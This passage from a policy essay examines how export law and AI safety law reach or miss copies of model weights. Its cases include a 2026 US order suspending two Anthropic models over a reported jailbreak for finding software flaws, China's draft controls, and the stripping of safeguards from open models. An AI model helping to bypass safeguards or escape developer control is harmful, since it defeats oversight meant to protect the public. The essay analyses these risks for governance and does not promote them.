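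A developer that needs a licence to send its weights to one laboratory in Germany could therefore put them outside the regulations by publishing them for everyone. There is some logic to this, since requiring a licence for one more copy achieves little when the file is on a public website. But it means that export law does not control publication, the kind of release that spreads a model furthest. The 2025 control had the same gap by design, because it covered only closed models.

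Thieves might also be able to use the exclusion. The exclusion depends on whether the public can get the file, so if a criminal group posted stolen weights online, people who later downloaded them could argue that the weights were now published. The group would still have broken other laws.

### The Fable and Mythos order of June 2026

In June 2026, the US government used export law against a hosted service for the first time. On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that required a licence for any export, re-export or in-country transfer of its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The letter also required a licence to release the models to any foreign person, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States.

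The order was an "is informed" letter, which BIS can use to tell one company, in confidence, that it now needs a licence for something. BIS does not consult the public first, and other companies may not know the rule exists. Anthropic announced the order the same day. A US official confirmed to Bloomberg that Commerce had sent it (*Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026), and Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June.

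Anthropic understood the order to cover anyone who used the models over the internet. It could not separate foreign nationals from Americans at short notice, so it switched both models off for every customer worldwide. Its older models stayed available. A company can estimate a customer's location from an internet address, but not their citizenship, and the order covered a Canadian in Chicago as well as one in Toronto. The law firm Greenberg Traurig advised AI developers and their customers to consider whether they needed internal controls based on users' nationality.

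The government's concern was apparently a jailbreak, a way of wording requests to get around a model's safeguards. According to press reports cited by Mayer Brown, an American company had told officials that researchers could bypass the safeguards and get the model to find unknown software flaws and write code to exploit them. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) gives a much milder account, in which Anthropic had received only verbal evidence of a technique that essentially asked the model to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. In a demonstration, the technique found a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known. Anthropic said other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them too.

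The two accounts are hard to reconcile without the government's evidence, which the letter did not include. Anthropic also had an obvious interest in describing the problem as small, but its broader argument doesn't depend on the problem's size. Anthropic doubts that any developer can make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks, so it combined refusals with monitoring and kept customers' data for 30 days to help it investigate attacks. It argued that if one narrow jailbreak were enough reason to withdraw a model, developers could hardly release any new ones.

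Access came back in stages. On 26 June, Lutnick sent a second letter exempting "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Anthropic said the government had approved the model for a group of American organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. The letter did not exempt Fable 5. According to Mayer Brown's account, dated 30 June, Mythos 5 was partly available and Fable 5 was still controlled.

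That same day, however, Anthropic announced in a post quoted by the software developer Simon Willison (2026) that Commerce had lifted the controls on both models and that the company would begin restoring access on 1 July. The requirement had lasted 18 days. Mythos had received a partial exemption on 26 June, but the control on it did not end until 30 June.

The order took effect within hours because the models were on Anthropic's servers. If a foreign company had held a copy of the weights, lawfully or not, the same letter would have forbidden some transfers of that copy but could not have switched it off. The government used export law, but a deployment limit stopped people from using the models.

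### Whether answering a prompt is an export

Suppose a chemist in Toronto sends a question to a model in Virginia and receives an answer. The weights stay in Virginia. A few paragraphs of text cross the border, and they may be about a harmless subject such as cooking.

The letter depended on treating this kind of access as an export of the model. A Harvard Law Review essay finds that a considerable stretch, particularly for foreign nationals inside the United States. A deemed export requires a "release" of technology or source code, and the user of a hosted model sees neither the weights nor the architecture. BIS explained in 2016 that briefly seeing an item is not necessarily a release, and that potential access is not a release because it doesn't reveal the technology. The essay accepts that giving a foreign engineer at Anthropic direct access to the weights probably is a release.

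BIS's earlier advice also favours the narrower view. In 2009, 2011 and 2014, it published opinions on cloud computing that companies have relied on ever since. According to Mayer Brown, BIS has consistently held that remote use of software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. The firm also notes that Congress is considering a Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS power over remote access. It argues that the bill would be unnecessary if BIS already had that power. This last point is weaker than the others, since legislators sometimes write a power into law just to settle a dispute about whether it already exists.

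The government's best reply is probably that access can be a kind of release if it lets someone copy a model's abilities through distillation, which means training a new model on the original's outputs. Harvard Law Review answers by comparing this to ordinary software. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and a computer translates it into object code that it can run. An expert can partly reconstruct the source code from the object code, with difficulty, yet the regulations exclude object code from deemed exports. The comparison is imperfect because distillation at industrial scale has become a practical way to build a competing model. Even so, the new model's developer never sees the original model's weights.

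The law professor Alan Rozenshtein has suggested another route, which treats the model's answer as the export instead of the model itself. If a model explained how to make a part for a controlled weapon, the explanation might itself be controlled technology, and sending it to a foreign reader would clearly release that technology. This seems a sounder basis for regulating a hosted service, and a developer could comply by filtering out such answers, without checking the nationality of users who make harmless requests. But the June letter named the two models without specifying any type of answer or the controlled items that the models could help someone make.

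The letter had other legal problems. It cited a regulation about military intelligence users in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela, but the letter applied to every foreign national. It also cited a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. Mayer Brown notes that Commerce had never treated an AI model, as opposed to its weights or source code, as controlled technology. The firm does think the models' reported hacking abilities gave the government some factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services.

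Anthropic might have invoked the exclusion for published software, which Harvard Law Review calls a plausible option. It seems doubtful that the exclusion would cover the weights, because people could use the service but nobody could download the weights.

Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to overturn the order, arguing in part that Commerce had exceeded its powers. Commerce withdrew the requirement a week later. The withdrawal did not settle whether access to a model is an export, so other developers could still receive a similar letter.

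### China's draft of October 2026

On 16 October 2026, China's commerce and science ministries proposed almost the opposite boundary in a draft that would add 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to the country's export control catalogue. The American research centre CSET explains in *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export [July 2025]* (2025) that the catalogue has two parts. The first lists technologies that nobody may export, and the second lists restricted technologies, for which exporters in practice have to apply for a licence.

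China's commerce ministry treats restricted technology as exported when it moves from China to another country, according to its answers to reporters in 央视新闻's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026). Installing a restricted model on machines abroad is an export, but offering the same model to foreigners through an API, an app, a website or subscription software is not. If the model in the example above were in Shanghai instead of Virginia, answering the chemist in Toronto would need no licence.

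The ministry also leaves out lightweight versions that run on a user's own device. Some weights leave China this way, so the ministry does not apply its test entirely consistently. It may consider small models harmless enough to ignore.

According to the Chinese magazine writer 荣智慧 (2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, a large model would be restricted if it was trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, had at least 2 trillion parameters, or had abilities that ranked among the world's top ten. The training threshold is the same as in the American control of 2025. The ability condition is relative, so a model can stop meeting it when competitors improve, without becoming any less capable.

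Some of the draft's limits depend on training data or purpose. It would ban exports of models trained on what China classes as core national data, and restrict exports of those trained on "important" data (a less sensitive category), whatever their size. It would also ban exports of technology that uses AI to generate malicious code, and of powerful agents built mainly for defence, critical infrastructure or sensitive government work.

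The draft also covers scaffolding, the software around the model. It would restrict agent technology that meets any one of several conditions, including the ability to split a job into at least 20 steps with set success rates, coordinate at least 60 agents at once, or choose correctly among at least 200 tools. These abilities depend partly on scaffolding, so a company might need a licence to export the scaffold even if the model inside it was already public.

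### How China treats open models

The draft doesn't cover technology already made public through open release or academic papers. Moonshot's Kimi K3 and the open version of Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max each have more than 2 trillion parameters, but their developers have published the weights, so 荣智慧 expects no real restriction on them. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters and ranks in the top ten, is also fully public. Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 exceeds the size threshold and is closed, so the exemption doesn't apply to it.

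A future open release would count as an export, but the developer would get an automatic licence, as 财新网's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026) also reports. The ministry promises to issue these licences almost immediately. The Chinese government would hear about a restricted model before its developer published it, and could in principle stop treating the licence as automatic if the model seemed too dangerous. This is an advantage over the American exclusion, which lets a developer publish without asking BIS.

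The draft is milder than some earlier ideas. Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls* reports that Chinese officials and companies had been discussing limits on foreign access since June, with options ranging from simple registration to keeping the most capable future models inside the country. The talks also covered unreleased models, according to a July Reuters report cited in AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026).

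### Registration before a final list

The consultation on the draft revision of China's catalogue of prohibited and restricted export technologies ended on 15 November. From the day of the announcement until a revised catalogue takes effect, anyone exporting a listed technology must first register with the commerce ministry, even if the export is already under way, according to the official text in 新华网's *两部门就修订中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录公开征求意见* (2026).

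Three situations require registration: selling ownership of the technology to someone abroad, licensing it for use abroad, and placing its owner or controller under foreign control. The ministry can add others. A change of control would have to be registered even if the weights stayed on the same server in Beijing.

This third situation resembles the case of Manus, an AI agent company that developed its technology in China and moved its headquarters to Singapore in 2025. Meta agreed to buy it that December for between $2 billion and $2.5 billion. China's state planning agency blocked the purchase in April 2026, and Manus announced in August that the deal was off. A rule that covered only the transfer of files across the border might not have applied to a transaction like this.

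Registration seems to be fairly easy. DeepSeek and MiniMax completed it within a week, then went ahead with open releases and overseas licensing, according to *谭谈：“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事* by 玉渊谭天 (2026), an account linked to the state broadcaster. *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (Stan, 2026) reports the account's assurance that AI companies could carry on selling as usual. The main details an exporter has to supply are the parties, the destination, the technology, its intended use and the expected price. These don't include how the recipient will protect the weights or limit the model.

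### Stolen copies, published copies and foreign hosts

The table compares what each measure would do in the situations that matter most for a copied model. The entries on theft are based on the general export rules, because none of the three measures was written mainly for stolen weights.

| Measure | Stolen copy taken abroad | Published copy | Copy run by a foreign host |
|---|---|---|---|
| US control on weights (January to May 2025) | An unlicensed export if the destination needs a licence; later transfers may need one too | Outside the control | Needs a licence in many countries |
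| Fable and Mythos letter (12 to 30 June 2026) | An unlicensed export to any country | Neither model was published | Needs a licence everywhere; foreign use of Anthropic's own service did too |
| China's draft (October 2026) | Probably an unlicensed export, though theft is not a listed case for registration | Outside the controls if already public; automatic licence for a new release | Needs a licence if the model is restricted; automatic on the developer's own cloud abroad |

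When model weights are stolen, export law gives prosecutors a second offence to charge and, more usefully, a way to act against people who help the thief. American regulations forbid anyone from knowingly buying, storing or using an illegally exported item. A hosting company in another country that ran stolen weights, knowing where they came from, could therefore break American law without dealing with the developer. The United States could then cut the company off from American chips and software. That is a serious threat to an ordinary cloud provider, but it would matter much less to an intelligence agency with its own data centre or a criminal with eight accelerators in a rented room.

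With the 2025 control and the June letter no longer in force, a thief who took an American model abroad would face the general export rules and laws against theft. The export rules mainly restrict exports to sanctioned countries and for certain military or intelligence uses. Sending the same file to a private company in a friendly country might not need a licence.

A lawful foreign host is the easiest case for export law, because both parties are known and someone must apply for a licence before the weights are transferred. The government can then refuse, or allow the transfer on conditions. China's automatic licence for a developer's own cloud abroad is based on the assumption that a model is less risky while its developer still runs it. That is reasonable for deployment limits, but the machines are in another country, where local staff or the local government may be able to gain access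 to them, and the weights are as easy to copy there as in China.

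## The argument that a legal bound must follow the model, and the objections

Export law and AI safety law each reach some copies of a model and miss others. How much the gaps matter depends on what a bounded-operation requirement is for. The argument that such a requirement must follow the model has four premises:

1. The requirement aims to prevent harm wherever the model runs.
2. Deployment limits restrict only the instances they surround.
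3. Weights can leave the developer's control, and nobody can recall them.
4. A new holder can run them on a large enough scale to do the harm.

If all of these are true, and a model would be dangerous without deployment limits, then those limits alone can't meet the requirement. The argument doesn't apply to a model that would be harmless without those limits, such as one that only sorts photographs.

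### How well the premises hold up

The premise about the law's aim is true of some laws but not others. A hospital regulator that wants to stop a chatbot from giving patients the wrong doses has good reason to look only at the hospital's own deployment. ControlAI and the sponsors of the American and British bills worry about much larger harms. An engineered virus is equally dangerous whether its maker used the developer's servers or a stolen copy of the model. A legislature could still regulate only licensed companies because they are easier to supervise, but its law would then have a narrower aim than these campaigners describe.

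The premise about deployment limits is nearly true by definition. The US standards agency NIST (2026) notes in its assessment of the open model GLM-5.2 that people who host an open model themselves can get around its safeguards, however well it resists trick prompts. Encryption can extend a developer's limits to approved machines elsewhere, but only until someone obtains a readable copy of the weights.

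Published weights cannot be recalled. As Özcan and colleagues put it, they have "no undo button". A developer with excellent security can fairly reply that its unpublished weights may never get out, so the strength of the argument depends on how likely that is to happen.

Recent tests support the premise about scale. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that in October 2026 the open model GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for six releases of the Firefox browser into working attacks, at roughly $1,000 each. Firefox's developers had published the fixes but not yet sent them to users, so an attacker could learn about a flaw from its fix. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), describes simulated attacks on a company network. A long run with the open model DeepSeek V4 Pro cost about $1.19 at list prices. The same amount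 of text from Anthropic's Opus 4.5 cost about $85, although DeepSeek's model did not get as far.

Epoch AI also found in 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the leading models from a year or less before. Hardware is therefore a weaker barrier to any given level of ability each year. The finding is about newer, smaller models, so it doesn't mean that a thief could run a stolen 1.4-terabyte file on a gaming computer.

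The argument does not establish that anyone can build an adequate model-level limit. Limits made by filtering the training data have held up best against retraining so far, but only in fairly small models, and most other methods fail quickly. If a model is dangerous because it is generally good at programming and planning, there may be no separate body of knowledge to filter out. A strict requirement would then amount to a ban on building that model. People who accept all four premises can still disagree about the law because they disagree about whether to give up such models.

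### How a small chance of escape changes the total risk

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that the first chemistry company's deployment limits cut the risk of a catastrophe 1,000-fold while the model stays on its servers, and that the weights have a 2% chance of getting out. Suppose also that an escaped copy is as dangerous as the original would be without any limits. The share of the original risk that remains is:

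0.98 × 0.001 + 0.02 × 1 = 0.02098, or about 0.021

The company has cut the risk about 48-fold, not 1,000-fold. Roughly 95% of the remaining risk comes from an escape, even though that happens only one time in 50.

The earlier formula for leaks extends this to other numbers, with q again the probability of an escape. If a is the share of the risk that remains under the deployment limits, and w the share that remains in an escaped and possibly modified copy, the total is:

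(1 − q) × a + q × w

| Change to the invented example | Share of the original risk left | Total cut |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.0210 | 48-fold |
| Deployment limits ten times tighter | 0.0201 | 50-fold |
| Escape ten times less likely | 0.0030 | About 330-fold |
| Escaped copy a tenth as dangerous | 0.0030 | About 340-fold |
| Escape ten times less likely and escaped copy a tenth as dangerous | 0.0012 | About 830-fold |
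| Open release with no model-level limit | 1 | None |
| Open release of a model a tenth as dangerous | 0.1 | 10-fold |

Tightening the deployment limits barely changes the total, because even perfect limits would leave the 2% chance of escape. Better security or a good model-level limit cuts the total to about a seventh.

If an escaped copy keeps no limits (w = 1), halving q through better security reduces the total more than halving a through tighter deployment limits whenever q is larger than a. Halving q removes (1 − a) × q / 2, and halving a removes (1 − q) × a / 2. In the example, q is 20 times as large as a, so the company should spend its next dollar on security if the two improvements cost about the same. If the chance of escape fell below one in 1,000, tighter deployment limits would help more.

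The example probably understates some risks and overstates others. A 2% chance of escape each year would add up to nearly 10% over five years. If thieves posted the weights online, thousands of people might run them, and w could be well above 1. A spy agency that kept the weights to itself might do less damage. Little public data is available for estimating q, so a regulator should be suspicious of a safety case that depends on a very precise figure for it.

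### Four ways for a law to follow the model

A law can follow a model by placing duties on everyone who holds a copy, requiring proof of a model-level limit before release or transfer, requiring developers to keep weights secure, or ordering people to destroy copies. The table shows how well each measure would work against a thief, a developer that publishes its weights, a buyer, and a host in another country.

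| Legal form | Thief | Publisher | Buyer | Foreign host |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duties on every holder | Works only if police find the thief | Covers everyone who downloads the model, but most are unknown | Works well | Needs a similar law abroad or conditions on export |
| Proof before release or transfer | No proof required, because a thief doesn't ask for approval | Works well, since it comes before the point of no return | Works well | Works if the sender is within the law's reach |
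| Duty to keep weights secure | Makes theft less likely but does nothing afterwards | Ends at publication, unless the law forbids publication | Must also apply to the buyer | The host's own government may still get access |
| Destruction of copies | Reaches only copies that officials find | Nearly impossible after many downloads | Easy to order but hard to verify | Needs help from a foreign court |

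Duties on everyone who holds a model, such as the ban on possession that Sanders and Casar propose, look the most complete as written, but they work best on people who would probably have obeyed a narrower rule. Like export law, they also let officials act against a hosting company that knowingly runs a stolen model, but they do little about someone who holds a model secretly and has their own hardware.

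Requiring proof before release suits publishers much better. The developer would have to show that a model-level limit withstands attacks within a stated budget while it still had the only copy of the model, so a failed test would at most prevent a product launch.

However, a rule that applied only to release and transfer would leave a large gap. A developer that kept its best model on its own servers would never have to prove anything about it, even though that model is the one most worth stealing. A duty to secure the weights as soon as they existed would fill the gap. The law could require strong security by default and relax it only for models whose developers had shown that the loss of the weights would be tolerable. Anthropic's 2023 commitment was based on similar reasoning and tied the need for security to what the model could do.

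Orders to destroy copies are mainly useful for finishing a transaction or a prosecution. If the first chemistry company sells its model outright, a regulator could require it to delete its own copies, which would leave one company to supervise instead of two. If a licence ends, an order could require the host to delete its copy and let an inspector check the disks.

### Buyers and restrictions that run with goods

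A buyer is easier to find than a thief, and the seller's contract could require the first buyer to follow safety conditions or pay damages. But if that buyer resold the weights, the new owner would not have signed that contract.

A "servitude" is a restriction that automatically binds later owners. *Contract-Wrapped Property* (D'Onfro, 2024) gives the example of landowners who divide a plot in two and sell the southern half on the condition that nobody hunts there. If they document and record the condition properly, it binds whoever later buys that half. In 1848, an English court made such conditions much easier to enforce on land, but courts have nearly always refused to enforce them on movable goods (chattels).

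The legal scholar Zechariah Chafee examined these refusals in a 1928 article, "Equitable Servitudes on Chattels", which began a scholarly debate that continues today. He found only a few cases in which courts had openly enforced such a restriction on goods. He also set out when he thought courts should enforce one, but D’Onfro explains that few courts have followed his approach.

In 1907, a federal appeals court stated the usual rule that knowing about a condition of sale is not enough to bind a buyer who never agreed to it. The court refused to hold a discount reseller to the prices that a drug manufacturer had set as a condition of sale. A California court made an exception in 1959. The first buyer of some damaged cans of Kraft fruit salad had promised to repackage them, and the court enforced that promise against a later buyer, largely to protect Kraft's reputation.

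The seller may also be able to sue a later buyer for interference with a contract if that buyer knew about the contract and deliberately caused the first buyer to break it. The seller would probably receive money and not an order to stop. Money is a reasonable remedy for lost sales of medicine, but it would be a poor one if the second owner of a chemistry model had already removed the limits and helped someone make a nerve agent.

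Courts had sensible reasons for refusing to enforce servitudes on goods, which are conditions that bind later owners. If every object could carry them, buyers would have to investigate the history of whatever they bought, and past owners could control property long after selling it. These objections are weaker for the most dangerous models, which are sold to few buyers, at high prices, with many lawyers involved. D'Onfro argues that courts should keep rejecting servitudes on goods, but that if courts do allow them, they should apply rules like the stricter ones for land. For models, that might mean a public register of weights and the conditions attached to them.

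In *Impression Products, Inc. v. Lexmark International, Inc.* (2017), the US Supreme Court considered an attempt to use patents for the same purpose. Lexmark sold printer cartridges at full price or at a discount of about 20%. Customers who took the discount signed a contract to use the cartridge once and return it only to Lexmark. A microchip on the cartridge also prevented refilling. Other companies bought the empty cartridges, bypassed the chip, and refilled and resold them. Lexmark sued these companies for patent infringement.

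The court ruled that Lexmark's patent rights in a cartridge ended when it sold that cartridge, regardless of any restrictions it had announced or the country of sale. Lexmark might still be able to enforce the contract against its own customers, but the refilling companies had never signed it. According to a passage quoted in Federal Circuit Patent Bulletin's *Impression Prods Inc v Lexmark Int Inc*, the same rule applies when a company licensed by the patent holder makes the sale.

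A model with refusal training and a safety contract is in much the same position as those cartridges, because a later owner can remove the technical limit and has not agreed to the legal one. A developer could try to avoid this by licensing the weights instead of selling them. Software companies have licensed their programs for decades, and D'Onfro explains that courts have read copyright law in ways that let some of those licences work much like servitudes. Licensing is less certain to work for weights, because a training program produces them and it is unsettled whether copyright protects them.

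Licences for open models often forbid certain uses, but these terms are hard to enforce. Özcan and colleagues recount that Meta's licence prohibited military use of its models, and people allegedly used them for military purposes anyway. A licence can give a developer grounds to sue a large company that breaks it openly, but it gives little protection against a foreign army or someone who downloaded the model anonymously.

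Contract law may be moving in the developer's favour. D'Onfro describes a manufacturer of roof shingles, Tamko, that sells its products with terms meant to bind even later owners of the house. Tamko keeps winning in court because judges treat these disputes as contract questions and overlook the old property rules. A safety regime shouldn't depend on that trend continuing. A legislature can instead impose a duty on every later owner of a model by statute.

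### Thieves and responsible use

One objection is that law binds people, not files, and that a criminal who steals weights won't obey a rule about them. This is a good reason not to rely on duties that begin only after a theft. It is a much weaker objection to a security duty or a model-level limit, because the developer has to provide those beforehand. Governments can require banks to have vaults even though robbers ignore banking law. The objection also partly supports the main argument, because if the thief won't obey any law, the only limits left on a stolen copy are those in the weights and the thief's shortage of hardware.

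A different objection is that harm depends on how people use a model. The AI researcher and entrepreneur Andrew Ng takes this view in *When Guardrails Go Wrong* (2026), a defence of open models written after the attack on Hugging Face. He compares a model to a hammer, which a manufacturer can make only so safe, and wants more emphasis on responsible use than on "safe" models. He cites the investigation of that attack, where investigators used an open model for work that closed ones had refused. He accepts that models should refuse some requests, such as those for detailed help with clearly criminal acts.

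But attackers can use the same open model, so it is disputed whether open release makes people safer overall. Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, argues in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* that the systems that stop one attack can help stop millions of others. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the same article, replies that a hospital can't change its methods in a week the way a ransomware gang can.

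The hammer comparison also leaves out copying. A person can swing one hammer at a time, but someone who has a model and enough machines can run thousands of instances of it. Laws against misuse are still necessary, and they may be enough for ordinary models. For a model that could help cause a catastrophe, punishing the user afterwards would come too late.

Rules about use can also be burdensome. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) examine a Texas bill that would have required risk plans and impact assessments when AI played a part in important decisions, such as hiring. They argue that its definition of a decision was so broad that a small business might have needed this paperwork to advertise a job on social media, because an algorithm would choose who saw the ad. They add that users usually can't detect the most worrying problems, such as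 a model that deceives them, because those problems arise in training.

### How quickly open models catch up

Protecting one company's weights may seem pointless if anyone can download a similar model a few months later. The gap between open and closed models is currently quite short. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures it by finding the first publicly available closed model that matched an open model's score on a general index. The leading open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November 2026 and 93 days behind on 3 December. The leading American open model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind on 3 December.

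Other measurements give different answers, partly because they test different skills.

| Source | What it compared | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro on a general index | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best open models since January on a general index | 4 months on average |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 on hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 on hacking | 4 to 7 months |

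CAISI, a US government centre that evaluates AI, put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier in April 2026. *How far behind are open models?* analysed 17 benchmarks and found a gap of 8 to 10 months on tests with private questions and 4 to 6 months on public ones. Developers can train on public tests or tune their models to do well on them, so the private results may be a better guide to how models perform on new problems.

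The short gap reduces the harm from a theft, because if thieves stole a released model today and an equally dangerous open model appeared in 93 days, they would have a head start of about three months. They might gain more by stealing an unreleased model, because companies often have stronger models than the ones they sell.

But the same gap also weakens the case for relying on deployment limits. After 93 days, a criminal could use the open model and avoid the first company's filters without stealing anything. The objection is therefore to laws that cover one developer but not others. Requiring model-level limits on every open release would address it, at least in countries that adopted the rule. Without such a requirement, each developer can truthfully say that its restraint makes little difference.

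A gap of a few months can still be valuable. AISI describes it as time for defenders to use the best closed models to find and repair flaws before criminals get similar abilities without safeguards. But the gap is shrinking, as AISI measured 6 to 10 months for most of 2025 and 4 to 7 months in its tests of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

An open model with the same general score as a closed one may lack a particular dangerous skill. If its developer had successfully filtered virology out of its training data, it could match the closed model on mathematics and programming without being much use to someone making a pathogen. A regulator should therefore compare models on the specific harm a limit is meant to prevent.

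### Benefits, power and free speech

Open models have benefits that hosted ones can't fully replace. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes speech models for the Māori language, which has no real commercial market, and an app that diagnoses cassava disease on a farmer's phone without a signal. A public consortium in Switzerland has released a national model with its training data and code. AISI adds that no provider can change or withdraw an open model that people have come to depend on.

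None of these examples requires a model that would be dangerous without limits, so a legal bound that applied only to such models would not affect the cassava app. It would affect people who want open versions of the most capable systems, and how much they would lose is hard to estimate. Özcan and colleagues found few studies of the economic effects of advanced open models and had to infer the models' value from research on open science and open-source software.

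The objection about power is harder to answer. If nobody may publish the best models, a few companies and governments will control them. Ng accuses closed-model companies of stoking fear to obtain rules that hold back their open competitors. Hosted access spreads some of the benefits but not the control. In June 2026, a letter from one government led Anthropic to switch off two models for customers worldwide. An independent body that approved releases could reduce the companies' influence over the rules, but it would have considerable power of its own.

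American free speech law also limits a government's power to restrict publication. In the 1990s, the mathematician Daniel Bernstein challenged a licence requirement for his encryption software, and a federal district court agreed that his source code was speech. The government later withdrew, so the case never became binding precedent. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) note that the appeals court in the same case distinguished source code, which people read, from object code, which instructs a machine. They conclude that the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms behind a model but not its weights.

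This seems reasonable, since nobody reads trillions of numbers for their message, but it isn't certain. Researchers do study weights and might argue that publishing them is part of scientific discussion. Mark and Scher think that an approval system for releases could survive even if a court decided that weights were speech, as long as developers could challenge decisions through proper procedures. Congress would probably have to pass a new law to create such a system. They are much less confident about secrecy rules for AI research, which a court would probably allow only to prevent a direct, immediate and irreparable threat.

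Speech law therefore mainly provides grounds for objecting to rules that require some forms of proof before a model is released. It has little bearing on a duty to secure unpublished weights, and a rule about running a model is less like a ban on speech than a rule about publishing one.

### Regulating the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan would avoid many of these difficulties by regulating large AI companies instead of particular models or uses. Their sample wording would cover anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous year, or planned to do so in the current one. They offer the figure as an illustration.

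They argue that limits based on training computation go out of date quickly. In 2024, OpenAI's small o1-mini model beat many larger models at mathematics and programming because of a new training method and extra computation when answering. Its training almost certainly used too little computation for SB 1047 to cover it. A law could instead apply to models with dangerous abilities, but developers would then have a reason not to look for those abilities. A company's spending is easier to check and changes less often.

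They also compare AI companies to banks. A change in a bank's procedures can make a safe financial product risky overnight, whereas a drug that leaves the factory in good condition usually stays that way. Like a bank, an AI company can make its models more dangerous by neglecting security or failing to vet its staff. In their view there is "no such thing as a safe model per se". One of their examples is a company with a very capable agent that lacks secret information about biological weapons and a weaker model that has it. A regulator might approve each model separately and miss the danger of using them together.

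This is a strong argument for supervising how developers store weights, protect their research and test their models. It is weaker once the weights leave the developer. A buyer or thief who spent nothing on research would fall outside the sample definition, however dangerous the model. Ball and Ramakrishnan don't propose company regulation as the only kind of AI law. Such regulation could impose the security duty, while a separate rule covered anyone who bought or published a dangerous model.

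### Releasing models in tiers

The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, proposes making access depend on demonstrated safety. Most models could remain open to everyone. If a model exceeds a certain level of risk but has clear scientific value, Özcan and colleagues suggest letting only approved researchers download the weights, much as UK Biobank gives approved researchers access to health data. Others would use the sandboxes mentioned earlier.

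In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel argue against leaving the decision to developers. OpenAI delayed the release of gpt-oss for extra safety tests in 2025. Within weeks of its release, DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar ability without presenting comparable tests. People also made hundreds of versions of gpt-oss without its safeguards. A shared standard would at least require each company to answer the same questions before publishing.

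Tiers fit the argument well, because the required proof grows with the danger and comes before release. But in the middle tier, as when encrypted weights are sent to many customers, each extra copy adds to the chance of a leak. If 20 universities each had an independent 2% chance of leaking the weights, the chance of at least one leak would be about 33%. Once one copy became public, the model would effectively be in the open tier. A sandbox avoids most of this risk, and researchers who need the raw weights could work on machines in a secure building.

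### An international halt

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose avoiding the most dangerous models altogether. A coalition led by the United States and China would forbid training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. It would also restrict research that could make superintelligence possible with less computing. People could keep using current AI systems. These limits are strict by today's standards, since training gpt-oss used about five times the maximum.

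If the agreement worked, no superintelligent model would exist, so nobody would have to design a bound for one or worry about copies of it. The agreement would also make it harder to run existing models on a large scale, because it would ban groups of chips more powerful than 16 of NVIDIA's H100 accelerators outside monitored facilities. A thief with 200 servers would be well above that limit. But a single server with eight newer chips, each about twice as fast as an H100, would be right at the limit, so the ban might not stop someone from running one stolen copy.

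The halt depends on countries watching each other's chips, and Scher and colleagues say governments don't yet have the political will for it. They estimated in November 2025 that a pause by the United States alone might last only about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. They expected another country's developers to catch up within a couple of years if the United States and China stopped together but didn't enforce the halt elsewhere.
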